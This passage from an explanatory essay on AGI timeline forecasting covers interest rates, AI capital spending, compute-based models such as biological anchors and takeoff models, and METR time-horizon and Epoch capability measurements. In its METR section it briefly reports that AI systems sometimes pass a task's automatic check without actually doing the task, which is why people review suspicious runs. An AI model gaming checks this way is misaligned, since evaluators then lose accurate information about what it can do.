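With ρ at 1%, σ at 1 and ordinary growth of 2%, the real rate is 3%. If everyone expected growth of 30% a year, it would be 31%. Expecting a catastrophe also raises the rate, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see. A yearly risk of extinction adds directly to ρ. Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded roughly 2.5% in 2025. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from the low rates when they wrote that markets expected neither such rapid growth nor a catastrophe within thirty years.

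That conclusion is sound if the alternative is a market *certain* of explosive growth. It is much weaker against a market that thinks explosive growth is possible. A bond pays the same number of dollars in either future, but a dollar is worth very little to people who have become enormously rich, so buyers value the bond almost entirely for the future in which nothing dramatic happens. Take the same values of ρ and σ, and suppose growth stays at 2% for ten years, after which there is some chance that it jumps to 30% for the next twenty:

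| Chance of the jump | Thirty-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 21.7% |

A 20% chance of the largest economic change in history adds 0.7 percentage points to the interest rate, which government borrowing or central-bank policy could easily hide. AGI might also bring less than 30% growth. The 35 Metaculus forecasters who answered a question about world economic growth five years after AGI had a median forecast of 7.4% a year, which gives an interest rate of 8.4% in the formula.

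Interest rates could also stay low even if some traders expect transformative AI soon. Someone who thinks rates are too low can bet against long-term bonds, but may lose money for years before being proved right, and the winnings would be of little use if AI had by then made everyone rich or killed everyone. Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI may also save more, which pushes rates down. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), looked at US bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024 and found that long-term yields typically fell. That is hard to reconcile with investors sharply raising their growth forecasts, though it could also reflect lower fears of catastrophe.

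### Capital spending as a forecast

AI companies' spending seems to imply a much bolder forecast. Sarma and colleagues estimate from 2025 figures that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta together spend more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure. Cyc, a knowledge base that was the most ambitious single project of the 1980s boom in expert systems, received about $500 million over a decade. Executives who spend on today's scale have far more to lose from being wrong than survey respondents do.

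But firms might spend just as much on AI without expecting AGI soon. Sarma and colleagues suggest that firms may invest because it would be catastrophic for a rival to reach AGI first. Suppose the directors of a $3 trillion company see a one-in-ten chance that a competitor's breakthrough will make it worthless. They could justify spending up to $300 billion to remove that risk, even though they think the breakthrough probably won't happen. Data centers can also pay for themselves through sales of AI services that don't require AGI.

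Heavy spending on AI is compatible with modest real interest rates, because investors may expect AI to be a very good business without expecting it to multiply economic growth. The spending is also linked to company leaders' public forecasts, since many of the firms investing most heavily also predict the earliest dates, and a bold prediction helps them raise money.

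## Models based on computing power

Most of that spending goes on chips and the buildings and electricity they need. One family of forecasts treats computing power as the main thing AI developers still lack. The forecaster estimates how many operations it would take to train a sufficiently capable AI and when a developer could afford them. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues found that models of this kind centred on the 2030s. The most influential one, from 2020, had a median of 2052, and much of the difference comes from how fast its author expected the inputs to grow.

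### The biological anchors model

In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy forecast when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", a single AI model that would count as transformative AI once many copies of it were running. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains her calculation step by step.

Cotra concentrated on compute for two reasons. Many of the algorithms behind modern AI are decades old and only became competitive when researchers could run them on much more powerful hardware. Compute is also easy to measure, whereas good ideas and useful data have no standard unit.

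Nobody knew how many operations a transformative model would need, so Cotra estimated how much computation had gone into producing the human brain, the one general intelligence known to exist. The estimate depends on what counts as the brain's training.

Cotra's lifetime anchor compares training an AI to a person growing up. A common estimate is that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 32 years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a person reaches adulthood after about 10²⁴ operations. This is the low end of Cotra's range. She put the median ten thousand times higher, at 10²⁸, partly because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. The low figure would also have implied that AI on the scale of AlphaStar, DeepMind's *StarCraft II* player, had a good chance of being transformative, which AlphaStar was not.

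The evolution anchor includes the computation it took to evolve the brain. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any time since the first neurons, and that the average one did as much computing as a nematode worm. The total is about 10⁴¹ operations.

For the three neural-network anchors, she estimated what it would take to train an artificial network as powerful as a brain, regardless of how the brain came about. She assumed that the network would need about as many operations as the brain to process one second of experience, or three to four words of text. She then used scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a network's size, its training data and its performance, to estimate the number of training examples.

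Cotra also had to estimate the length of a training example, which she called the effective horizon length. This is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. If the task is answering true-or-false questions about a sentence, one sentence may be enough. If the task is running a company, the results may take months to appear. Cotra considered lengths from one second to a billion seconds and divided them into three ranges. She thought the horizon length was the largest source of uncertainty in the model.

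The genome anchor also assumes the brain's computing speed, but with only as many parameters in the network as there are bytes in the human genome. Its training examples are very long, because a genome can be judged only by how an animal carrying it fares over its life. Cotra gave this anchor little weight because the networks of the time looked nothing like a genome.

| Anchor | Median requirement (operations, using 2020 algorithms) | Weight |
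|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (up to 17 minutes) | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (up to 12 days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (up to 32 years) | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| All of the above are much too low | | 10% |

The middle of the combined distribution falls among the medium-horizon estimates. PaLM, a large Google language model from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, ten orders of magnitude less. (An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.)

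David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020. His main criticism, in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, was of its "ecumenical" approach. Cotra kept every anchor and mixed them by weight, which leaves the result very wide. A commenter there describes the standard way to combine independent measurements of a single quantity, which is to average them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. If two estimates are 10³² and 10³⁸, each uncertain by two orders of magnitude, averaging the exponents gives 10³⁵ with an uncertainty of only 1.4 orders, while an equal mixture has an uncertainty of 3.6 orders.

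Mixing the estimates seems right because the lifetime and evolution anchors are competing accounts of what a developer would have to reproduce, and a number halfway between them would fit neither. But the data don't determine the weights, so Cotra chose them by judgment.

### From a requirement to a date

Cotra then compared the requirement with what a developer could afford in each year:

affordable effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic gain

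She expected spending on the largest training run to double every two years from 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP, a limit she based on megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. She also expected the price of a computing operation to halve about every two and a half years and algorithms to double in efficiency every two to three years, with limits on both. Together, these trends would multiply affordable effective compute by about 2.5 each year.

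As a simplified example, suppose that in 2025 a developer spends $1 billion on a training run and gets 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, or 10²⁷ operations. If algorithms are four times as efficient as in 2020, this is equivalent to 4 × 10²⁷ operations with 2020 algorithms. The medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10³⁴, about 7.5 million times as many. If the total grows 2.5-fold a year, it reaches that level in 17 or 18 years, around 2043. Cotra repeated the calculation for a range of requirements under each anchor, and her limits on algorithmic progress push many of the dates later.

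The full model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the early probabilities were too high because regulation or some other unforeseen obstacle could delay progress. She also thought the later ones were too low because researchers would probably find approaches other than scaling up 2020 methods.

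When Epoch AI reviewed AGI forecasts in 2022, its staff gave the biological anchors model half of the total weight among formal models. By then, Cotra had revised her personal forecast to a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a median of 2040, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. She had lowered the bar for what would count as transformative and become more confident that deep learning would reach it.

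Both forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, concluded in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that Cotra had been right about scaling and had foreseen the AI boom, but that a date in the 2050s was no longer plausible. He put current opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s, though a few months later the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median of 2050 for a demanding definition of AGI. Cotra has turned to different evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she extrapolates from how much AI speeds up AI research.

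### How far an error moves the date

Let R be the requirement, E the effective compute that a developer can afford today, and g the yearly growth of E in orders of magnitude. The wait in years is then

t = (log₁₀ R − log₁₀ E) / g

If effective compute grows by g orders of magnitude a year, an error of k orders of magnitude in the estimated compute requirement moves the forecast date by k/g years. Suppose Cotra's estimate is a thousand times too low, an error of three orders of magnitude. The true date would be six years later than the forecast if effective compute grows about threefold a year (0.5 orders of magnitude), but only two years later if it grows about 32-fold a year (1.5 orders of magnitude).

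The choice of biological anchor therefore matters much less when growth is fast. The short-horizon and long-horizon anchors are five orders of magnitude apart, which is ten years of growth at 0.5 orders a year but little more than three years at 1.5. Even the thirteen orders between a human lifetime and the whole of evolution take less than nine years at the faster rate. Cotra's assumptions amount to about 0.4 orders a year, so in her model those thirteen orders take more than 30 years.

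The forecast is then more sensitive to the growth rate than to any plausible correction to the nematode count. With six orders of magnitude still to go, a growth rate of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year means a wait of 12 years, while a rate of 1.5 means a wait of four.

Rapid growth also can't last if much of it comes from spending. Suppose that, of the 1.5 orders of magnitude a year, 0.5 come from larger budgets, 0.2 from cheaper operations and 0.8 from better algorithms. A $1 billion training run growing by 0.5 orders a year would cost about $300 billion after five years, roughly 1% of US GDP, which is Cotra's ceiling on spending. Total growth would then drop to 1.0 orders a year. If algorithmic progress also slowed to 0.3, because laboratories could no longer keep enlarging their experiments, growth would return to 0.5 orders a year, and a thousandfold error would again shift the forecast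 by six years.

The spending ceiling delays only the late end of a forecast. If a forecaster thinks AGI needs 6 to 12 more orders of magnitude, growth of 1.5 orders a year without a ceiling would bring it in four to eight years. With the ceiling, 6 orders would still take four years, because spending would not yet have reached its limit. But 12 orders would take 14 years, because the first five years would cover 7.5 orders and the remaining 4.5 would take nine more years. This is one source of the long late tails in AGI forecasts.

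### The dispute over the brain analogy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI for more than twenty years, argued in a 2021 essay that the anchors provide no information about when AGI will arrive. He called biology-inspired timelines a trick that never works. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reviews the dispute.

Yudkowsky thinks that comparing a computer's operations with the brain's is as useless for forecasting AGI as comparing their power use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but computers use power so differently that nobody would forecast AGI by asking when a computer would first draw 20 watts. In his view, the number of operations an AGI needs depends on how well its designers understand what they are doing. They might need far fewer than any anchor suggests if they understand enough, but otherwise they might match an anchor and still fail to build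 an AGI.

He also objected that forecasters had tried this approach before. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power and expected supercomputers to match it by about 2010. Supercomputers reached his figure but did not become intelligent. Yudkowsky was also suspicious of a median thirty years away, because for decades forecasters had been saying that human-level AI was about thirty years away.

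Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on these questions, agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard but still defended the model. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he argued that it is useful for limiting the range of reasonable dates. Training one gigantic model with 2020 methods is a wasteful way to build transformative AI, so if a developer could afford to do it that way by a certain year, better ideas could only bring the date forward. Karnofsky's own forecast, which was deliberately loose and drew on several models, put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

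Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason not to treat 2052 as an estimate. It is a much weaker objection to treating 2052 as an upper limit, because designers who understand more need less compute, which would bring AGI earlier, as Karnofsky allows. But the limit assumes that 2020 methods would work with enough compute, which Yudkowsky disputes. If something other than compute is missing, AGI could come after Cotra's dates, however much developers spend.

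Events since then have supported each of them on a different point. Developers have got much further by scaling up neural networks than Yudkowsky's argument suggested. But better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result much faster than Cotra assumed, which is how Yudkowsky thought the anchors would fail. Karnofsky's reading holds up, but knowing that transformative AI will probably come before 2060 doesn't help someone decide whether to be ready by 2028 or by 2040.

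### What three later models changed

#### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023) bases its estimate on measurements of language models instead of the brain. A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, and its loss measures how poor its predictions are. Scaling laws describe how loss falls as training compute grows. Loss approaches a minimum above zero because human writing is never completely predictable.

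The distance between a model's loss and that floor is the average amount of evidence per token that a machine rather than a person wrote the text. An ideal judge who starts at even odds needs about 2.2 units of evidence to become 90% sure. That takes 220 tokens if each supplies 0.01 units, or 22,000 tokens, the length of a long scientific paper, if each supplies 0.0001. A model whose papers are indistinguishable from a scientist's throughout can presumably do that part of a scientist's job.

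The compute needed to reach that point is again an upper limit, since an AI can be very useful without imitating anyone perfectly. The limit is high because, under the scaling law that DeepMind published in 2022 with its Chinchilla model, making the indistinguishable passage ten times longer takes about three million times as much compute. Epoch AI's forecasters therefore had to judge what passage length matters and how far human judges fall short of ideal ones. Those judgments partly fill the role that the horizon length has in Cotra's model.

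#### Davidson's takeoff model

In Cotra's model, AI has no effect on the speed of progress until transformative AI arrives. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, changed this in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). In his model, AI takes over a rising share of tasks as effective compute grows, including some in chip design and AI research. This work improves hardware and algorithms, which makes effective compute grow faster.

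The rate g therefore rises as AGI gets closer, so the last few orders of magnitude go by more quickly than the earlier ones. Davidson's best guess was that it would take about three years to get from AI that could do 20% of cognitive work, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of it. The tasks depend on one another, which slows the loop. If AI does 90% of the work of designing a chip, the project still has to wait for the people doing the other 10%, and then for a factory. The AI Futures Project later built its own model around the same loop.

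Feedback has the opposite effect to a spending ceiling. It brings the possible arrival dates closer together, so an error in the estimated computing requirement shifts the forecast less. How uncertain the date is therefore depends on whether feedback or the spending ceiling takes effect first.

#### GATE

GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, calculates spending on AI, whereas Cotra had to assume how fast budgets would grow and where they would stop. It combines a model of AI development with a model of the whole economy. As effective compute grows, AI can do more tasks, which raises output. Investors then decide how much of that output to put into more chips and research instead of consuming it. Spending stops rising when further investment no longer pays or when expanding any faster would cost too much, rather than at a fixed ceiling of 1% of GDP.

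Unlike real investors, the investors in GATE know what AI will be worth. In Epoch AI's runs, the best level of investment was far above what companies were actually spending. Companies may be underinvesting, or they may not believe the model's assumptions about automation. GATE is most useful for exploring what would happen if they did believe those assumptions.

### Faster algorithms and smaller training runs

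The inputs have changed a great deal since 2020. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated algorithmic progress by putting many models and benchmarks on a single scale, so that models could be compared even if they had never taken the same tests. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given point on the scale fell by a factor of about six each year.

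A sixfold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency is 0.78 orders of magnitude a year, about twice the combined rate of Cotra's three trends. Over five years, it makes algorithms nearly 8,000 times as efficient, compared with about four times under her assumption of a doubling every two to three years. At the pace of Cotra's model, making up that difference would take more than eight years. Multiplying 4.5 by six gives total growth of 27-fold a year, or 1.4 orders of magnitude, close to the faster of the two rates used above.

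#### Kaplan's figures

The compute factor in that product now looks doubtful. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. That count covers later stages of training as well as the initial one. He added that public estimates of the models' training compute have typically been too high.

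The word "most" in the statement leaves room for exceptions. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. But he lowered his own estimates. He had thought that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with the compute of about 50,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, and he now guesses half that.

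Misjudging the level of training compute affects a forecast less than misjudging its growth rate. If everyone overestimated training compute fourfold, or by 0.6 orders of magnitude, the forecast date would shift by only about five months, assuming effective compute grows by 1.5 orders of magnitude a year. Epoch AI put GPT-4, from 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Growth of 4.5-fold a year would bring the largest models of 2026 to nearly 2 × 10²⁷. Nesov's working figure for Fable 5.0 is 3 × 10²⁶, which would mean growth of only about 2.5-fold a year. The gap is large, though the comparison is crude because it spans two companies and the GPT-4 figure is itself a public estimate.

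In a model that tracks raw compute, this would appear as a slowdown, though the capabilities of AI systems kept improving quickly. Anyone who had fitted such a model to the inflated estimates would also have credited chips with gains that came from algorithms. They would therefore expect progress to stall when budgets stop growing, and would be too confident about the date. Forecasters can project chip production some years ahead from factories under construction, but they have no comparable way to project advances in algorithms.

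#### Why compute still matters

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since laboratories need it to find better algorithms as well as to train the final model. A small final training run can therefore depend on research that used far more compute. Karthik Tadepalli makes a similar case for the importance of compute in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026). He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute is the computing power available for experiments. If AI multiplied a laboratory's research labor by ten and its compute for experiments stayed the same, progress would be only about 3.5 times as fast.

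Some algorithmic gains also depend on large scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a network at a time. It might save 10% of the compute in a training run of 10²⁰ operations but make a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. If training runs stopped growing, gains like this would shrink. Every model in this section multiplies a compute trend by an algorithm trend in some form, which treats the two as more independent than they are.

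#### When loss and capability diverge

Kaplan's data also pose a problem for the Direct Approach. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, but scored 137 to o3's 149.

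The opposite has also happened at OpenAI, where METR estimates that loss has been falling four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, without a matching acceleration in measures of capability. The comparisons are imperfect because the two companies measure loss on different text. Still, a forecast that uses compute to predict loss, and then loss to predict capability, can now overestimate or underestimate capability at the second step.

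#### Secrecy and thresholds

Laboratories usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons, so forecasters have had to guess the main input to their models. Sarma and colleagues recommend independently stress-testing compute models, as is done with climate models, but outsiders can't do this properly without the laboratories' numbers. Anthropic's disclosure revealed the error in the public estimates only after the models had come out.

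Regulators who use training compute to decide which models to cover have the same problem. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss some highly capable models. Anthropic had supported that threshold as a starting point in California's AI safety law, SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish thinks regulators should also consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

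## Extrapolating what AI systems can do

Kaplan's figures suggest that AI can improve quickly without a matching rise in training compute, so forecasters may do better to measure what AI systems can do and extend that trend. The best-known measurement is METR's time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It measures the length of task an AI can complete, in hours of skilled human work.

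### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long people take to do each task. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as quickly as they can. The version of the test that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, which take people from a second to more than 20 hours. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check the result. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's figure for those.

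METR then runs an AI on every task several times and records which attempts succeed. People review suspicious runs, because an AI sometimes passes the automatic check without doing the task.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve, which describes how the chance of success p falls as the task length t grows:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR's estimates imply an h of about 12 hours and a β of about 0.6. The formula gives an 82% chance of success on a one-hour task and 30% on a 48-hour task. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is about 70 minutes for this model. Taken literally, the curve would put the 99% horizon at about 20 seconds, but METR doesn't publish that figure because it would need many more very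 short tasks to measure it.

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, which the AI usually finishes several times faster. The even odds of success are an average across such tasks, so the odds on a particular one may be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so a two-hour task is one a freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the code might need much less.

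### The doubling time

Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. In January 2026 METR changed the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes how the set grew from 170 tasks to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Recent progress then looked faster:

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
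|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row is a weak test of the new tasks, because METR reused its earlier estimates for the oldest models instead of rerunning them. In the second row, the doubling time falls from about five and a half months to a little over four, though the AI systems had not changed. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% on the new tasks, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

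The choice of starting year matters even more than the choice of tasks. Seven months is the average since 2019 and four months is roughly the average since 2023, so forecasters must decide whether the recent pace will continue.

### From 16 hours to a month and a year

METR's estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from March 2026, was at least 16 hours, or two working days. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. A year is about 2,000 hours, or 7.0 doublings.

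| If the horizon doubles every | One-month tasks | One-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Spring 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 7 months | Early 2028 | Spring 2030 |

The 16 hours is a lower bound, because METR could not determine how much better the model was. Each doubling of the starting point would make every date in the table one doubling time earlier. METR's 95% interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. If the starting point were 55 hours and doubled every four months, AI systems would have reached the one-month mark in September 2026 and would reach the one-year mark in late 2027.

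Newer results make the top of that interval look too high. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presents METR's latest measurements, which use an expanded set with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months. Starting from 16 hours in March, task length would have reached about 45 hours by Astra's release in September if it doubled every four months, and 29 hours if it doubled every seven, so a 40-hour week fits the faster pace better. If task length then doubled every 3.6 months from 40 hours, models would reach one-month tasks in spring 2027 and one-year tasks in spring 2028, nearly the same dates as in the first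 row of the table. The comparison is rough because the tasks have changed again.

People who rely on the slower trend have tended to guess low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a record horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. The long-run trend alone would have given less than 20 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her software forecasts already seemed much too conservative. The horizon reported in November, a working week, is at about the 80th percentile of her January forecast.

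### Running out of long tasks

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model can do and harder ones that it can't. By early 2026 it had too few of the harder ones. Only five of the 228 tasks last 16 hours or more, and none lasts more than 30. METR's *February 2026 progress report* called the set nearly saturated, and in May METR added a warning to its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

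The intervals had already become very wide. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR stressed that warnings about noise in these results were meant literally, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. If four people each attempt a one-month task, METR must pay for 668 hours of skilled work to get a single data point, and some of the four may fail. METR had human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Measurements of longer horizons therefore depend more on guesses about how long the work would take.

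#### Testing the assumptions

In March 2026, after correcting a mistake that had inflated recent horizons by up to 20%, METR published a study of how much its other modelling choices mattered. The effects on the 50% horizons of recent models were as follows:

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the set | Often a factor of two either way |
| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% lower with reasonable alternatives |
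| Leaving out publicly available tasks | Usually small, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 |
| Errors in the task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower, with anything from 0% to 60% possible |

Estimates near the limit can behave oddly. METR took Opus 4.6's record and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. Although this could only improve the model's record, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on trivial tasks make the fitted logistic curve shallow, so it doesn't drop to 50% success until the tasks are longer. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, and it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. With more tasks beyond 30 hours, the far end of the curve would depend less on the results for short tasks.

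About 15% of METR's tasks are public, which creates a risk of contamination, where test questions or answers get into a model's training data. Excluding these tasks lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also does well on similar tasks elsewhere. METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can change the result.

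If METR overestimates the length of some tasks and underestimates others, the errors don't simply average out, because the tasks labelled as the longest are disproportionately ones it overestimated. Models that complete those tasks then get too much credit. METR found that a fifth of its estimated lengths were probably off by more than a factor of four.

#### Why the trend is more reliable than the level

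*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with the uncertainty in the human times included. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, because the times from successful attempts alone understate the difficulty of tasks that some people fail. Most of METR's adjustments lowered the horizons instead. An error that affected all the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

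This makes sense, because multiplying every horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler could not test for one error that would change the slope. If more skilled people did METR's harder tasks, the times recorded for those tasks would be too short relative to those for easier tasks, and growth would look slower than it was.

Nguyen and Fithian found that among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones are barely harder for AI systems than shorter ones. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of task length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023, and the best models had reached an hour by early 2025, so some of the fast growth since 2023 came from crossing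 this easier range. That can't explain all of the growth, because horizons have kept doubling beyond the range since early 2025.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's problem is common among benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems. Once the best models score close to 100%, a benchmark can no longer show which is better. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* says this tends to happen within one to three years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining 41 benchmarks into a single scale, using the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

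The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. It estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark at the same time, so that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where α describes how sharply a benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

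Suppose α is 1 and an old model scores 50% on an old benchmark. A newer model scores 90% on the same benchmark, so it is 2.2 units above the old model. The newer model scores only 20% on a harder benchmark, so that benchmark is 1.4 units above the newer model. If a third model scores 60% on the harder benchmark, it is about 4.0 units above the old model, although the two never took the same test. Epoch AI can keep extending the scale this way as long as people keep writing harder benchmarks and enough models take both old and new ones.

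The index covers more kinds of ability than METR's tasks, and it doesn't require timing people for a month. But it has no natural unit. A horizon of 40 hours has a rough everyday meaning, while an index value is meaningful only in comparison with those of other models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a value of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, which was above the trend Epoch AI had fitted to earlier reasoning models. A forecaster can't tell from that score how far away AGI is, because nobody knows what AGI would score.

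A model's score can also change after its release. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Fable 5.1 a score of 164. The 23 October issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gave it 166, presumably because Epoch AI had added new results and re-estimated the scale. Lee also split the index by subject. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, but 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 led with 167. A forecaster who cares about automating software development would rank the two models differently from one who looks only at the overall index.

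A combined index is no better than the tests in it, and many benchmarks have mistakes in the questions or the scoring. Epoch AI has begun reviewing benchmarks individually. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported that Epoch had verified one, found flaws in three, and could not judge another four because too little information about them had been published.

### Which score would count as AGI

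The forecaster has to choose a threshold for AGI, because neither a horizon nor an index value defines it. A month and a year are both popular horizon thresholds because they are round numbers. Going from a month to a year takes 3.6 doublings, or 14 months at the faster pace and 25 months at the slower one.

The forecast also depends on the success rate required. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was 3.1 hours, about a fifth of its 50% horizon. Someone who needs 80% reliability on tasks of the same length has to wait another 2.4 doublings, or between 9 and 17 months. An employer who needs 99% might wait much longer. But 50% could be enough where answers are easy to check. For example, an AI can try a mathematical proof many times and only has to succeed once.

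A larger problem is that horizons have mostly been measured on software tasks, where AI is advancing faster than in most fields, while AGI has to cover nearly everything. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. If AI's horizon in some essential kind of work is a thousand times shorter than in software, it is ten doublings behind, which is more than three years at four months per doubling and almost six at seven. The date of AGI would then depend on the slowest essential field.

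Horizons differ a lot even within software. In April 2026 METR reported early results from MirrorCode, a benchmark in which AI agents rebuild existing programs. The agents completed some tasks that would take a person weeks, including rebuilding a 16,000-line program, when the best horizons on METR's main set of tasks were measured in hours. An existing program gives the agents an exact target to check their work against, which most projects lack.

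#### Exponential or faster

Kwa and colleagues found that exponential growth fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The doubling time has fallen since then, which could mean that growth switched once to a faster exponential or that it keeps speeding up.

A good argument for growth that keeps speeding up is that a two-year project doesn't require very different skills from a one-year project, so later doublings may need less additional ability than earlier ones. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon would then go from 16 hours to a year by about the end of 2027 instead of mid-2028. It would also pass every finite length within 40 months, because 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … adds up to 40. This is possible in principle, since an AI that can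 manage any project a person can would have no meaningful upper limit on its horizon.

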